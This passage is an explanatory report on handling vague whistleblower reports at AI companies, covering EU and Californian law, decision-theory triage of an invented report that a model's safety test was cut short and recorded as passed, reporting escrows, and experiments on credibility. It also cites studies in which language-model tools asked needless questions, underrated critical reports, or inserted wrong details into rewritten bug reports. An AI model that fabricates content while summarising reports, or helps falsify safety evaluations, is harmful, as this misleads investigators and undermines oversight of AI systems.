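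The Directive protects a wider group than SB 53, including contractors' staff, former employees and job applicants. Companies must open their internal channels to their own workers but can choose whether to open them to anyone else. A contractor's employee who saw the test stop would be protected but might not be able to use the AI company's channel, and might have to report to a public authority instead.

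A company must acknowledge a report within seven days. It must then have an impartial person or department follow up diligently, stay in contact with the reporter and ask for further information where necessary. The reporter doesn't have to answer. Within three months of the acknowledgement, the company must tell the reporter what action it has taken or plans to take, and why.

The Directive doesn't define diligence, but it defines follow-up as any action to assess the accuracy of the allegations and, where relevant, to address the breach. Its examples include "the closure of the procedure". The recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain the articles, give lack of sufficient evidence as a possible ground for closing a case. A company can therefore close a vague report without an investigation. But it would struggle to call its follow-up diligent if it closed the invented report on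 arrival, when a question or an afternoon's log search might have identified the test.

The company can't close the report without giving its reasons. "Too vague" would be a reason, but "we could not tell which model you meant" would be a better one, because the reporter might be able to say which one.

A company may also hold a report for a while. According to the recitals, if it is still deciding what to do after three months, it should tell the reporter this and what further feedback to expect. It must record every report, but it must not keep the records longer than is necessary and proportionate. An intake team that holds a vague report in the hope that another report will match it should therefore write down why and set a date to review it.

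Anonymous reports are an exception, because each member state decides whether companies must accept and follow up on them. In a country that doesn't require this, a company could ignore the invented report without breaking the Directive's follow-up rules. But if somebody later identified its author and retaliated, the author could still claim protection.

A team filling in missing facts may not reveal the reporter's identity, or anything from which others could deduce it, to people outside the authorised staff without the reporter's explicit consent. Even asking a test's manager for the names of those in the room could break this rule. When reporters supply information, even trade secrets, they don't break their duty of confidentiality if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the information was necessary to reveal a breach.

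### When authorities may close a report or put it later in the queue

The Directive also lets member states give the public authorities that receive reports three powers to manage their workload. An authority may close a case if, after properly assessing it, it finds the breach clearly minor. It may close a repetitive report that adds no meaningful new information to one it has already dealt with, unless new circumstances justify a different response. In both cases it must tell the reporter its decision and reasons. When many reports arrive, it may deal with serious breaches first, but the deadline for feedback stays at three months, or six in justified cases.

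None of these powers is aimed at vague reports. A falsified safety test wouldn't be clearly minor, and an authority that doesn't know which test was falsified has little basis for calling it minor. An authority also couldn't close a second report about the same contractor as repetitive while the first was still open, because that power applies only once the earlier case has ended. Even then, a new date or site might be meaningful new information.

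The Directive gives companies no equivalent powers. They can presumably put less effort into a trivial report and start with the most serious one, since diligence depends on the circumstances. But they must acknowledge and give feedback on every report that falls within the rules, however many arrive.

### Protection for reporters who have only a suspicion

To qualify for protection in the EU, a reporter needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true when they reported it and that it fell within the Directive's scope. Reportable information includes reasonable suspicions, breaches that are very likely to happen, and attempts to conceal a breach. The recitals extend protection to people who raise reasonable concerns without positive evidence, but not to those who pass on unsubstantiated rumours or hearsay. Reporters don't lose protection because of an honest mistake or their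 motives for reporting.

Legal protection therefore depends on the basis for the report, not on how detailed it is. Somebody who watched a test stop but never learned the model's name has a stronger claim to protection than somebody who knows the exact run number but heard about it third-hand. A short, vague message rarely shows whether the reporter saw the event, which is another reason to ask how they know.

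Once someone shows that they made a report and then suffered harm at work, the court must presume retaliation, and the employer has to justify its action. California's rule is harder for employees, who must first show that retaliation contributed to the harm.

Reporters also keep their protection if they go public after reporting to an authority that takes no appropriate action by the deadline. They can go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent danger to the public interest. A company that closes a true report too quickly may therefore see it made public.

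### The EU AI Act and the AI Office's reporting tool

The EU AI Act applies the Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025), the Commission says this protection starts on 2 August 2026. Older rules, such as those on product safety, already covered some concerns about AI.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the European Union's AI Act. The rules on high-risk AI systems now start in December 2027 and August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Until the relevant rules apply, an employee who reports that a high-risk system fails to meet them may find it hard to show a breach of the AI Act.

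The invented report concerns a general-purpose model. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, so a false test record could be a breach. But the report is about "the next model", which the company may so far have used only internally, and Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether risks that come only from internal deployment qualify. A reporter who is unsure which model was involved may therefore be unsure whether they are protected.

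The AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces parts of the AI Act, opened a reporting channel in November 2025. The *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts reports from people with a professional connection to providers of general-purpose models, or of AI systems within the office's remit. They can write in any EU language, attach documents, and stay anonymous while using a secure inbox to follow the case and answer questions. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the office confirms receipt within seven working days, says within 14 whether the matter falls within its powers, and gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

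AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) adds that three dedicated staff receive all the reports and that reporters don't need definite proof. AIWI expects the office to assess a concern and give feedback even if it turns out not to be a violation. AIWI advised the office on the channel's design and acknowledges that it can't verify how the protections work in practice. People outside the EU can also use the tool, but using it wouldn't give an employee in California EU protection from retaliation.

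The European Commission expects more detail from people who use its other channels. Its public *AI Act Complaint Tool* requires a name, contact details, the country of the incident and a detailed description. Under its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, companies that build on somebody else's model must supply enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged infringement. The invented report would not meet either requirement. It makes sense to ask less of insiders, because they take a greater personal risk and can supply missing facts later through the inbox.

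Even so, a message that is vague to people inside a company can be useless to people outside it. The invented report doesn't name the company, which the company's own intake team would already know. Koivula and Koch advise people to prepare a dated timeline and to say which rules they think somebody has broken. For those who can't do that yet, they point to Psst, a nonprofit service that stores encrypted information and lets a user ask for contact only if others raise similar concerns. This resembles holding a report, except that the reporter decides when the company hears about it.

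### Other bills and the lack of official figures

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and AIWI still referred to it as "envisioned" that November. The bill would give federal protection to AI workers in the United States who report certain legal violations, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. That threshold resembles California's, so vague reports would raise similar difficulties. The bill deals with retaliation and wouldn't tell companies how to triage reports.

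New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state after determining that one has occurred. A vague staff report may lead a company to that determination, but the deadline gives the company no reason to decide quickly.

There are no official figures yet on how many reports staff have made under SB 53. From 1 January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish an annual summary of reports from covered employees, and the Office of Emergency Services must do the same for critical safety incidents. In the EU, member states send the Commission yearly figures on reports to public authorities and the resulting investigations, if those figures are available centrally. The Commission's page on the AI Office's tool gives no count. None of these duties covers reports that stay inside a company. California's summaries will also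 leave out any report that officials haven't reviewed, including vague reports from the public that nobody opened.

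## The reasoning for investigating, asking, holding or closing

The companies' policies and the law largely leave intake teams to decide which vague reports deserve their time. According to decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, a team should investigate a report if the harm the inquiry would avert, on average, is worth more than the hours it takes. The numbers used here are illustrative, and a real team would substitute its own.

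### When an inquiry is worth its hours

Let p be the probability that the report is true, H the harm that an inquiry could avert if it is true, and c the inquiry's cost in staff hours. It is easiest to measure H in hours too, by asking how many hours the company would willingly spend to avert the problem if it knew the problem was real. An inquiry is then worth making if

p × H > c

or, put another way, if p is greater than c ÷ H. If the inquiry might miss a real problem, the team should also multiply the left side by the chance of finding it.

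Take the invented report of the stopped safety test. Before it arrived, the team might have put the chance that somebody had falsified a test on the next model at 5%. Suppose that staff are three times as likely to send such a report if the problem is real as if it isn't. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds by three, from 1 to 19 to 3 to 19. That makes p about 14%. (Hotlines in other industries measure how often reports prove true, which could replace some of this guesswork.)

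Suppose also that H is 1,500 hours, or about nine months of one person's work. This is an average, since most of the tests that somebody might cut short would have found nothing alarming and a few would have revealed a dangerous ability. H covers only the harm that the inquiry could still prevent, so it may shrink once the company has released the model.

Checking all eighty tests would take forty working days, or 320 hours, and would avert an expected 210 hours (14% of 1,500), so the full search isn't worth doing. If the reporter had named the test, checking it would take four hours, which would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.3%. Without the name, the allegation is just as likely and just as serious, but checking it takes eighty times as long, so the probability has to exceed 21%.

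Using a script to look for short runs in the logs can sometimes shorten the search without the reporter's help. Suppose the script takes four hours and would catch a real case 60% of the time. It would avert 126 hours of harm on average, minus four hours of work for each harmless short run it turned up. If the script found nothing, p would fall from 14% to about 6%, and the full search would be an even worse use of time.

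Suppose an engineer makes a precise report of something minor, naming the person, date and document involved in a missed sign-off on an internal tool. The report is 80% likely to be true, the harm is worth 50 hours, and checking takes 20, so checking averts two hours of harm per hour of work. Running the script for the stopped test averts about 31, so the team should do that first, even though the allegation about the test is probably false. The full search averts only 0.7 and should come after the sign-off check. But if H were 15,000 hours instead of 1,500, the full search would avert more than six and would go before the sign-off check.

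When several reports are worth investigating, their order matters because harm may continue while a report waits. *WSRPT is 1.2259-competitive for Weighted Completion Time Scheduling* (Jamalabadi and Schwiegelshohn, 2023) describes a standard rule, which is to divide each job's weight by its length and do the jobs with the highest ratios first. For a safety report, the weight would be the expected harm from each day of delay. Each job delays the next by its own length, so a short job should go before a long one that is equally urgent. With one investigator, this order minimises the total weighted completion time. With several working in parallel, the total is at most about 21% above the minimum. The rule ignores deadlines, so a report about a model due for release on Friday may need to be investigated earlier than its ratio suggests.

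### Asking before searching

Suppose a clarification request takes an hour of staff time and has a 40% chance of producing the name of the test, whether or not the allegation is true. For the stopped test, the team would have a 40% chance of preventing 210 hours of harm with four hours of checking. After subtracting the hour spent on the question, asking would save about 81 hours on average. A full search would lose 110 hours, and closing the report would gain nothing.

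*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, order a test between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one. An intake team can use the same method to choose between closing a report, asking a question, and investigating at once.

The thresholds depend heavily on how much of the benefit of finding the problem would be lost by waiting. If waiting a week for an answer would lose a tenth of that benefit, the team should ask first whenever p is between about 0.5% and 84%. If the release is so close that waiting a week would lose half the benefit, the upper threshold drops to about 26%. At 14%, the team should ask about the stopped test and wait for the answer in both cases. Above the upper threshold, it should start the full search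 immediately but still ask, because an answer on the third day could save most of the work. So the team will nearly always want to ask, and the harder decision is whether to wait for the answer before searching.

A question is only worth asking if some possible answer would change what the team does. Asking whether a contractor ran the test could cut the search in half. Asking which department the reporter works in might do little to narrow down eighty tests, and it would make the reporter easier to identify. Counting the hours a question saves leaves out that risk, so the team should choose questions that save the most work while revealing the least about the reporter.

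### Five reports and sixty hours

The team will have other reports to triage besides the stopped test. Suppose it has five in total, which arrived in the order shown, and 60 hours before the release. The logs don't include planned run lengths, so the team can't use the script. We again measure harm in hours, and we assume that an unfinished investigation finds nothing.

| Report | Chance it is true | Harm averted if true | Average harm averted | Hours to check as received | Hours to check if clarified |
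|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed sign-off on an internal tool | 80% | 50 | 40 | 20 | Already precise |
| Contractor said to rush its tests | 20% | 1,000 | 200 | 40 | 10 |
| Stopped safety test | 14% | 1,500 | 210 | 320 | 4 |
| Shared login to a test system | 60% | 200 | 120 | 25 | Already precise |
| Old results on a safety dashboard | 90% | 100 | 90 | 15 | Already precise |

If the team took the reports in order of arrival, it would check the sign-off and the contractor and then run out of time. If it accepted only precise reports, it would check the sign-off, the login and the dashboard. It could also rank the reports by harm averted per hour and skip any that no longer fit in the time left, or send a question about each of the two vague reports before ranking them.

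| Method | What the team investigates | Average harm averted |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | Sign-off and contractor | 240 |
| Precise reports only | Sign-off, login and dashboard | 250 |
| Rank by harm averted per hour | Dashboard and contractor | 290 |
| Ask two questions, then rank | Depends on the answers | About 400 |

Ranking the reports helps a little, but asking the two questions, which takes two hours, helps much more. If both reporters answer, the team can check everything except the sign-off. If neither does, it checks the dashboard and the contractor, as it would have done without asking. Even if reporters answered only one question in ten, the average would be about 316. The team can check the dashboard while it waits, because that check is worth doing whatever the answers are.

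Handling reports in order of arrival seems to work reasonably well in this example only because the stopped test didn't come first. If it had, the team would have spent all 60 hours on it and finished less than a fifth of the search. Accepting only precise reports makes the workload predictable, but the team would ignore the two reports with the most harm at stake.

### Adding weak reports together

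A report that doesn't justify a search on its own is worth holding because a second report may make the search worthwhile. The first report about the stopped test raised the odds of a real problem from 1:19 to 3:19. If a second person independently reports the same thing, and that report is also three times as likely if the problem is real as if it isn't, the odds rise to 9:19, or a probability of about 32%. The full search would then avert about 480 hours of harm for 320 hours of work.

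This calculation fails if both people are repeating one rumour. If the second reporter heard the story from the first, they might have been just as likely to write in if it were false, so their report adds nothing and p stays at 14%. A partly independent second report might be only one and a half times as likely if the problem is real as if it isn't, which would raise p to about 19%. The team should therefore ask each reporter how they know and when they first heard, and look for details that a rumour wouldn't include. Ayres and Unkovic (2012), in *Information Escrows*, argue that similar details in harassment complaints are strong evidence when the accusers didn't know about each other, but much weaker once the first accusation is public, because later accusers may be copying it, or it may have led them to reinterpret what they saw.

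Vague reports also match by accident. "Somebody cut a test short" could match almost any complaint about testing. A file of 100 held reports contains 4,950 possible pairs, and if 1% of unrelated pairs look alike, the team will find about 50 false matches. A shared contractor, month or type of test is a better reason to combine two reports.

Assessors can easily misread colleagues' silence as evidence against a report. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026) models staff in Britain's National Health Service who jointly decline to back up a whistleblower. In the model, an assessor who knows that they declined should leave the probability that the report is genuine unchanged, while one who takes the missing support at face value wrongly lowers it. If somebody later confirms that the colleagues were concealing something, the probability should rise, because the model assumes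 people are more likely to risk a cover-up when a report is genuine. So if three of the four people who watched the test won't discuss it, p should stay at about 14%.

Adding up reports can also change what people report. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) models an offender who may face several accusers and compares rules for combining the accusations into a verdict. It finds that combining accusations can distort witnesses' incentives, so that each report is weaker evidence of whether an offence took place, and offences become more common. The model deals with punishing a person, and searching a log is a much milder step. It seems reasonable to combine weak reports when deciding whether to search, but riskier when deciding whether someone is guilty.

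### What a silent closure costs

The rule so far ignores the effect of each report on later ones. An employee who hears nothing after making a report may not make another, and may tell colleagues not to bother. Surveys and cases from AI companies provide some evidence of how often this happens. In the calculation, this risk counts against closing a report.

The five reports above would avert 132 hours of harm each, on average, if the team could check them all. Suppose that one in ten closures without an explanation deters a later report. Each unexplained closure then adds up to 13 hours of expected harm. That easily justifies spending half an hour on a question or an explanation, but not the full search for the stopped test, which loses 110 hours. Deterrence alone would justify the search only if closing the report deterred a later one nearly every time. The risk of deterring later reports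 is therefore mainly a reason to close reports with an explanation and an invitation to send more, and only occasionally a reason to investigate.

### Reporting under threat

Investigating can discourage reports too, if it exposes the people who make them. Chassang and Padró i Miquel model this problem in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019). A monitor sees what an agent does and sends a message to a principal, who can't verify it but can intervene. The agent, who may misbehave, threatens to retaliate against the monitor if the principal intervenes.

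A manager at a testing contractor might cut tests short and warn the staff that somebody will be punished if the AI company ever inspects. If the company inspects after every complaint and at no other time, an inspection proves that somebody complained. Complaining then raises an employee's chance of punishment from zero to 100%, so the threat is as strong as it can be. If the company instead inspects after 60% of complaints, and 20% of the time when nobody has complained, complaining raises the chance of punishment by only 40 percentage points. The manager also has to either punish people who stayed silent or not carry out the threat. A company that responds too readily to reports can therefore stop receiving them.

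This company ignores 40% of complaints, which would be hard to defend if they concerned a dangerous AI system. Adding routine checks seems a better way to get the same protection. If the company ran the log script on every test each month, it could follow up a report about a short run without doing anything unusual. The model also gives a reason not to be reassured by few complaints, since the laboratory may be well run or staff may have been threatened into silence.

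Some experimental evidence supports the idea. For *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues surveyed workers at a large Bangladeshi garment manufacturer by phone. In one version of the survey, the system automatically recorded a random subset of answers as complaints, so no recorded complaint proved that the worker had made one. Compared with asking directly, this raised the reporting rate for physical harassment by 290% (from 1.5%), for sexual harassment by 271% (from 1.8%), and for threatening behaviour by 45% (from 9.9%). In *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, Chassang and Zehnder also found that the method worked better than direct questions in the laboratory.

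An intake team couldn't use this method on written reports, because the team would have to invent some of them. But a company could use it in a staff survey, for example by asking whether people had seen anyone cut a safety test short that quarter. The answers would give the team a better starting probability than a guessed 5%, though they wouldn't identify a specific test.

### Escrows that wait for a second report

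An information escrow deals with the fear of being the only one to complain. The reporter deposits an allegation with a trusted intermediary, who passes it on only if a set number of others make a matching allegation. Ayres and Unkovic proposed this mainly for sexual harassment at universities, but also for whistleblowing. Depositors don't know whether they are the first, so later allegations are less likely to copy earlier ones. An escrow also suits people who aren't sure that what they saw was wrong.

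Ayres and Unkovic simulated professors who each harass up to four students. They assumed that 10% of victims would complain directly, that 5% of those would switch to the escrow, and that 15% of victims who would otherwise stay silent would use it. The escrow raised the average chance that a harasser would face an investigation from 27.3% to 31.2%. But nearly 75% of deposits went unmatched, and this rose to 97.1% when the escrow required three matching allegations instead of two. When they assumed that 70% of victims would complain directly, the escrow slightly reduced investigations because it diverted more complaints than it attracted. It also always helped harassers with only one victim. They got their inputs by informally asking professors and students, so the direction of these effects is more informative than their size.

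An escrow would help an AI company most if many staff were staying silent and several had seen the same problem. In one version of the example, four people watched the stopped test, so a match is possible. But if only one of them makes a deposit, the allegation could stay in escrow while the company releases the model. Ayres and Unkovic would let depositors go ahead alone at any time, which seems essential for urgent dangers.

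Vague reports are also hard to match with each other. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (2018) describes a cryptographic escrow in which each user chooses how many matching allegations must exist before the system reveals theirs. Two allegations match only if their structured fields, such as the name of the accused and the type of offence, are identical. If one person enters a contractor's name and another leaves that field blank, the system won't match their reports. Looser matching, such as by department, would catch more vague reports, but Ayres and Unkovic warn that it needs more human judgement and a threshold that is hard to set.

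Psst, a nonprofit that stores concerns from tech workers, connects two users with similar concerns only if both consent, TIME reported when the service launched in January 2025. *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* (Jones, 2025) reports that staff were matching concerns by hand that August while Psst developed an algorithm. Hand matching is slow, but a person can see that two differently worded reports describe the same problem.

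Psst received roughly 100 requests for support in its first year, including 55 deposits, and found at least one match, according to *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*, an article from the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). Most people wanted to speak to a lawyer immediately. Psst co-founder Jennifer Gibson told GIJN that people increasingly hold only small pieces of the puzzle, which makes matching both more useful and more difficult.

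### Guessed probabilities and exaggerated dangers

These probabilities are guesses, but a rough guess is often enough to choose the next step. The script for the stopped test is worth running at any probability above about 0.4%, and the full search only above 21%, so two colleagues who put the chance at 5% and 20% would both run the script. A team that refuses to estimate and investigates only precise reports is still acting as if the vague ones were worth nothing.

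The estimate of harm is a more serious weakness. Reasonable people could differ by a factor of a hundred over how much harm a falsified safety test would do, and a manager who wants to avoid an inquiry could choose a low figure. It would help to set ranges for each type of allegation before anyone knows whom a report concerns. The team can also record its estimates and compare them with what investigators find, although it will learn little about the reports it never checks.

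The other objection is that a large enough H outweighs any small probability, so staff would soon learn to jump the queue by mentioning a catastrophe. Once people write "catastrophic" as often in empty reports as in true ones, the word no longer raises the probability, and the team should ignore it. The team should base H on what the system could do and what the test was for, not on the reporter's adjectives. It can also investigate in stages, responding to a grave allegation immediately with a question and a four-hour search, and doing more only if the probability still justifies it.

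If the company believed that averting the problem was worth 50,000 hours, the full search would be worth doing at any probability above 0.64%, including the 6% that remained after the script had found nothing. Forty working days is little time by comparison, so the company should find extra staff instead of making the other reports wait. If it can't, several such reports will need the same hours, and the team will have to rank them by harm averted per hour, like any others. It might also reserve a fifth of its time for less serious reports, partly because its estimates of grave harm are the ones most likely to be wrong.

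## Experiments on how people judge anonymous and incomplete reports

In several experiments, professionals received the same allegation in different forms. They generally found anonymous reports less credible but didn't always spend less investigating them. Few experiments vary how much detail a report contains, and the clearest one found only a small effect on spending.

### Anonymous reports and the people who judge them

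An early experiment that later researchers built on can no longer be used as evidence, though its finding may still be true. *Effects of Anonymous Whistle-Blowing and Perceived Reputation Threats*, by James Hunton and Jacob Rose, appeared online in 2010. It described giving an allegation of false financial reporting to 83 audit committee members, the directors who oversee a company's accounts. They reportedly found the allegation less credible, and assigned fewer resources to it, when it came through an anonymous channel. The journal retracted the paper in 2015. According to the notice, Hunton and Rose's *Retraction* (2015), Hunton's university had found compelling evidence that he fabricated data in two other studies without his co-authors' knowledge. The notice says he had also generated the data for this paper and gave the journal nothing to support them. Retraction Watch's *Former accounting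 prof adds his 32nd retraction* (2015) covers the wider case.

Guthrie (2008), in *The Effects of Reputation Threat and Whistle-Blowing Report Source*, adapted the same case for 47 chief audit executives, who run companies' internal audit departments, and 47 deputies. They rated the anonymous version as less credible but didn't allocate significantly less money to investigating it. Their comments suggest that they deliberately set their doubts aside and meant to investigate fully. But the money was imaginary, and audit executives know what a diligent answer looks like, so their doubts might have more effect on real budgets.

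Guthrie also varied how the alleged fraud happened. In one version, the wrongdoer exploited serious weaknesses in financial controls that internal audit had already evaluated, which implied that the auditors had missed something. In the other, the wrongdoer got around the controls. Participants felt more responsible for the fraud in the first version and found it less credible. Again, this didn't significantly change their budgets. The published version, *Chief Audit Executives' Evaluations of Whistle-Blowing Allegations* (2012), covers 79 participants and reports that they allocated more to investigating the allegation that implicated them. People may therefore find a report less credible when it reflects badly on them, even if they still agree to investigate it. At an AI company, the engineer who designed the testing process shouldn't estimate the likelihood that somebody falsified a test.

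In another experiment, anonymity did reduce the effort people intended to make. Kaplan, Lanier and colleagues (2020), in *External investigators' follow-up intentions when whistleblowers report healthcare fraud*, asked experienced healthcare investigators to imagine working for an insurer that had received a report of billing fraud. The investigators found a named caller more credible than an anonymous one and were more inclined to follow up. The difference in credibility statistically explained the whole difference in their intentions. Whether the caller had already confronted the wrongdoer made no significant difference. Perhaps the audit executives felt obliged to investigate because the problem was inside their own company, while an insurer's investigators are used to choosing among many outside cases. If so, an intake team might behave more like the insurer's investigators as its queue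 grows.

Darjoko and Nahartyo (2017) found in *Efek Tipe Kecurangan dan Anonimitas terhadap Keputusan Investigasi Auditor Internal* that internal auditors were less likely to respond to alleged earnings manipulation than to alleged asset theft. Anonymous reports were again judged less credible. The report of the stopped safety test is more like an allegation of earnings manipulation than one of theft, because nothing is missing and somebody could defend the recorded pass as a judgement call.

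### Leaving out half the detail

Young, Courtney and colleagues (2020) came closest to isolating the effect of vagueness, in *The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility*. Their 301 participants were recruited mainly from associations of compliance and accounting professionals. Each read an exchange between an investigator and an accountant at a fictitious glass company. In the full version, the accountant alleged that the chief executive planned to backdate sales documents so that about $2 million of revenue would count towards the previous year.

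Some participants saw all of this information in the first message and others saw half of it. The investigator then asked for more. Depending on the version, the accountant supplied the rest, replied without adding anything, or didn't answer. Participants rated the report's credibility from 0 to 100 and chose how much of a $100,000 budget to spend investigating it. The table gives the average for each group of about 30 people.

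| What the accountant did | Credibility, anonymous | Credibility, named | Budget, anonymous | Budget, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave full detail, then didn't answer | 73 | 78 | $63,000 | $64,000 |
| Gave full detail, then had nothing to add | 79 | 78 | $69,000 | $62,000 |
| Gave half, then supplied the rest | 74 | 81 | $55,000 | $63,000 |
| Gave half, then declined to say more | 72 | 77 | $59,000 | $58,000 |
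| Gave half, then didn't answer | 65 | 81 | $57,000 | $57,000 |

When the accountant never supplied the missing half, the average budget was about $57,600, 11% less than the $64,500 for a report that was complete from the start. Credibility was about 3 points lower. If detail made no difference, a budget gap at least this large in the expected direction would appear about 3% of the time, and such a credibility gap about 6% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong. Anonymity lowered credibility by 6.5 points on average but changed the budget by less than $500. In this experiment, missing detail seems to have affected the budget more than anonymity did, but credibility less.

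Anonymous reporters who gave half the detail and then ignored the investigator's question received the lowest credibility rating, 65. Those who replied only that they couldn't add anything received 72. Named reporters were not rated lower for staying silent. An intake team could therefore tell anonymous reporters that "I can't say more" is a useful answer. It should also be careful about drawing conclusions from silence, since the reporter may not have logged in again.

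Anonymous reporters who supplied the missing half when asked were rated about as credible as those who had given everything at once and then gone quiet. Their average budget was the lowest in the table, but this may well be chance, because with groups this small, two budgets would have to differ by roughly $14,000 to be distinguishable from noise. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether a good answer to a clarification request restores the effort lost because of a vague first message.

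Even the shorter version was much easier to check than the report of the stopped test, which would require a search through eighty tests. Participants knew which company and financial year their report concerned, and they had the company's accounts and an organisation chart. The experiment measured how professionals react to less detail, so it does not show how they would react to a report missing the one fact they need to start checking.

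None of the experiments above varied the supporting evidence or compared accusations against senior and junior people. They dealt with financial wrongdoing, which auditors know how to investigate, while a reviewer of a report about a model's dangerous abilities may not know what a proper check involves. An AI company could run a more relevant experiment quite cheaply by giving its reviewers invented reports that differ only in whether they name the test.

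### What makes people report, and report in detail

Protecting reporters brings in more reports, but the extra reports don't necessarily help investigators. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) describes a laboratory experiment in which protection increased reporting of misbehaviour but did not improve detection or deterrence, as the theory had predicted it would. An earlier version, *Whistle-Blower Protection*, compares two legal standards. When protection depended only on what the reporter believed, both true and fraudulent reports increased, and the fraudulent ones weakened prosecutors' incentive to investigate. A stricter standard based on facts reduced these problems. The 2020 version concludes that false claims and less informative reports do not fully explain why detection and deterrence failed to improve.

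These results suggest that the laws in California and the EU, where protection also depends on belief, will lead to some baseless reports. That doesn't justify a company demanding proof. Someone who saw a test stop early can't know whether the facts will support them, so a stricter standard would discourage people with vague concerns. Participants in the experiments also play for small sums over an hour or two, while an engineer who makes a report risks a career, whether the report is true or false.

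Financial rewards also made people more willing to report in several experiments, including *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2018), which studied rewards together with the expectation of public approval or disapproval. But a company would probably pay only for reports it could substantiate, so people with vague concerns based on partial information would have little to gain. It is also difficult to pay anonymous reporters without learning who they are.

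The evidence on anonymous channels is less consistent. Guthrie cites a 2007 study by Kaplan and Schultz suggesting that an anonymous channel may reduce people's intention to report through any channel. In the survey of Bangladeshi garment workers, by contrast, disguising their answers sharply increased reports of harassment. The results may differ because people trusted the protection to different degrees. In related online experiments, participants thought that online reporting systems protected anonymity better than telephone hotlines or an open-door policy, under which staff talk to a manager directly.

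Software bug reports offer better evidence on how to get more detail. Like a safety report, a bug report is often useless if it lacks one technical fact. *BRQGen* (Sungur, Köşüş and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Song and colleagues that compared a fixed template with an interactive system for reporting bugs. Novices described an average of 3.5 steps for reproducing the bug with the template and 6.7 with the interactive system. *BRQGen* also cites research in which people who report bugs complained that many problems don't fit the template. Forecasts about AI systems often wouldn't fit a template either.

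Asking for missing information quickly may also help. Sungur and colleagues examined two open-source projects, the Brave web browser and Home Assistant, which controls devices in the home. When maintainers asked within an hour, the reporters who answered typically did so in about half an hour for Home Assistant and an hour and a half for Brave. When maintainers took more than four hours to ask, the typical reply took about 10 and 13 hours respectively. Reporters who never answered had also waited longer to be asked. The study was observational, and maintainers may have responded faster to people who were still at their computers. But an intake team can put a first question in the automatic acknowledgement with almost no effort.

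About two-thirds of people replied when the maintainers asked them for more information. The earlier calculation for the stopped test assumed only a 40% chance that a question would produce the test's name. Some caution still seems right, because a reply may not contain the missing fact, and people who report bugs want their software fixed and rarely fear retaliation. In the experiment by Young and colleagues, the investigator asked an open question, whether the accountant could provide any additional information. The experiment didn't test a specific question such as "was this before or after the March release?", so it can't show whether open or specific questions work better. None of these experiments tested whether promising a reply makes people more willing to report.

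### AI tools that sort or question reports

Language models can write clarification requests, but they also ask many unnecessary questions. Sungur and colleagues gave three models 427 incomplete bug reports and compared the models' questions with the 1,073 that maintainers had asked. The models' questions covered 35% to 52% of the maintainers' questions overall. They covered 51% to 64% of those that the project's template already answered, but only 28% to 46% of those specific to the case. For the stopped test, a model with this pattern would probably ask which system was involved, but might not ask whether the run had a log entry.

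The models were much worse at recognising when they didn't need to ask a question. Of 429 reports that maintainers had resolved without further questions, the models judged between 0.2% and 17% complete. When the researchers counted only gaps that a model had rated as serious, this rose to 48% to 67%, but the models then also judged 11% to 19% of the incomplete reports complete. These were small, cheap models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and stronger ones may well do better. An unnecessary question is only a nuisance to someone reporting a software bug, but it could expose an anonymous employee, so it seems best for a person to approve each question before the system sends it.

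Letting a model fill in the gaps itself is riskier. Sungur and colleagues describe an earlier tool that rewrote bug reports without consulting the people who filed them, which raised the incidence of wrong information from 2.9% to 13.7%. If a similar tool rewrote the report of the stopped test, it might insert the name of a model the reporter never mentioned, and investigators could spend days on the wrong logs. Any summary should therefore stay attached to the original message.

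*Machine Learning to Prioritize High-Severity Patient Safety Events for Institutional Investigation* (Chen, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested models that decide which reports people should read first. It used 101,239 incident reports from a Canadian hospital system, about 1% of which concerned severe harm. The best model placed 83% of the severe events among the 200 reports it ranked highest. Ranking by the severity that staff chose when reporting placed only 41% there. This suggests that an intake team shouldn't set priorities by the reporter's rating alone.

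However, the hospital's specialists had sent only 2,675 of those reports to a committee for a full severity review. In the full dataset, Chen and colleagues treated all the others as not severe. If the specialists had overlooked a serious report because it was vague, a model trained on that data would learn to overlook similar ones. An AI company that trained a model on its own past decisions would have the same problem and far fewer reports to learn from.

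*Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* (2026) found that models made a more dangerous kind of error, rating critical reports too low. After extra training on bug reports, Llama 3 missed 64% of the critical ones and Qwen 2.5 missed 31%. Most of the missed reports were rated "major", one level down. If people read everything that Llama 3 rated major or above, they would catch 95% of the critical reports but have to read 57% of the test set. With the original collection's mix of severities, they would have to read about 74% of the reports. The paper recommends using such models as a second opinion and having a person check the result.

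*Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes a language-model agent that both questions customers and routes their cases. In tests on synthetic scenarios, it classified cases up to 30.6% more accurately than the older system. An automated evaluation agreed with human raters 76% to 92% of the time on objective criteria, but only about 60% of the time on qualities such as empathy and frustration. This lower agreement matters for safety reports because a frightened employee may stop answering if the questions seem careless. If a company receives only a few reports a week, a person can read them all and write the questions, so a model would save little time.

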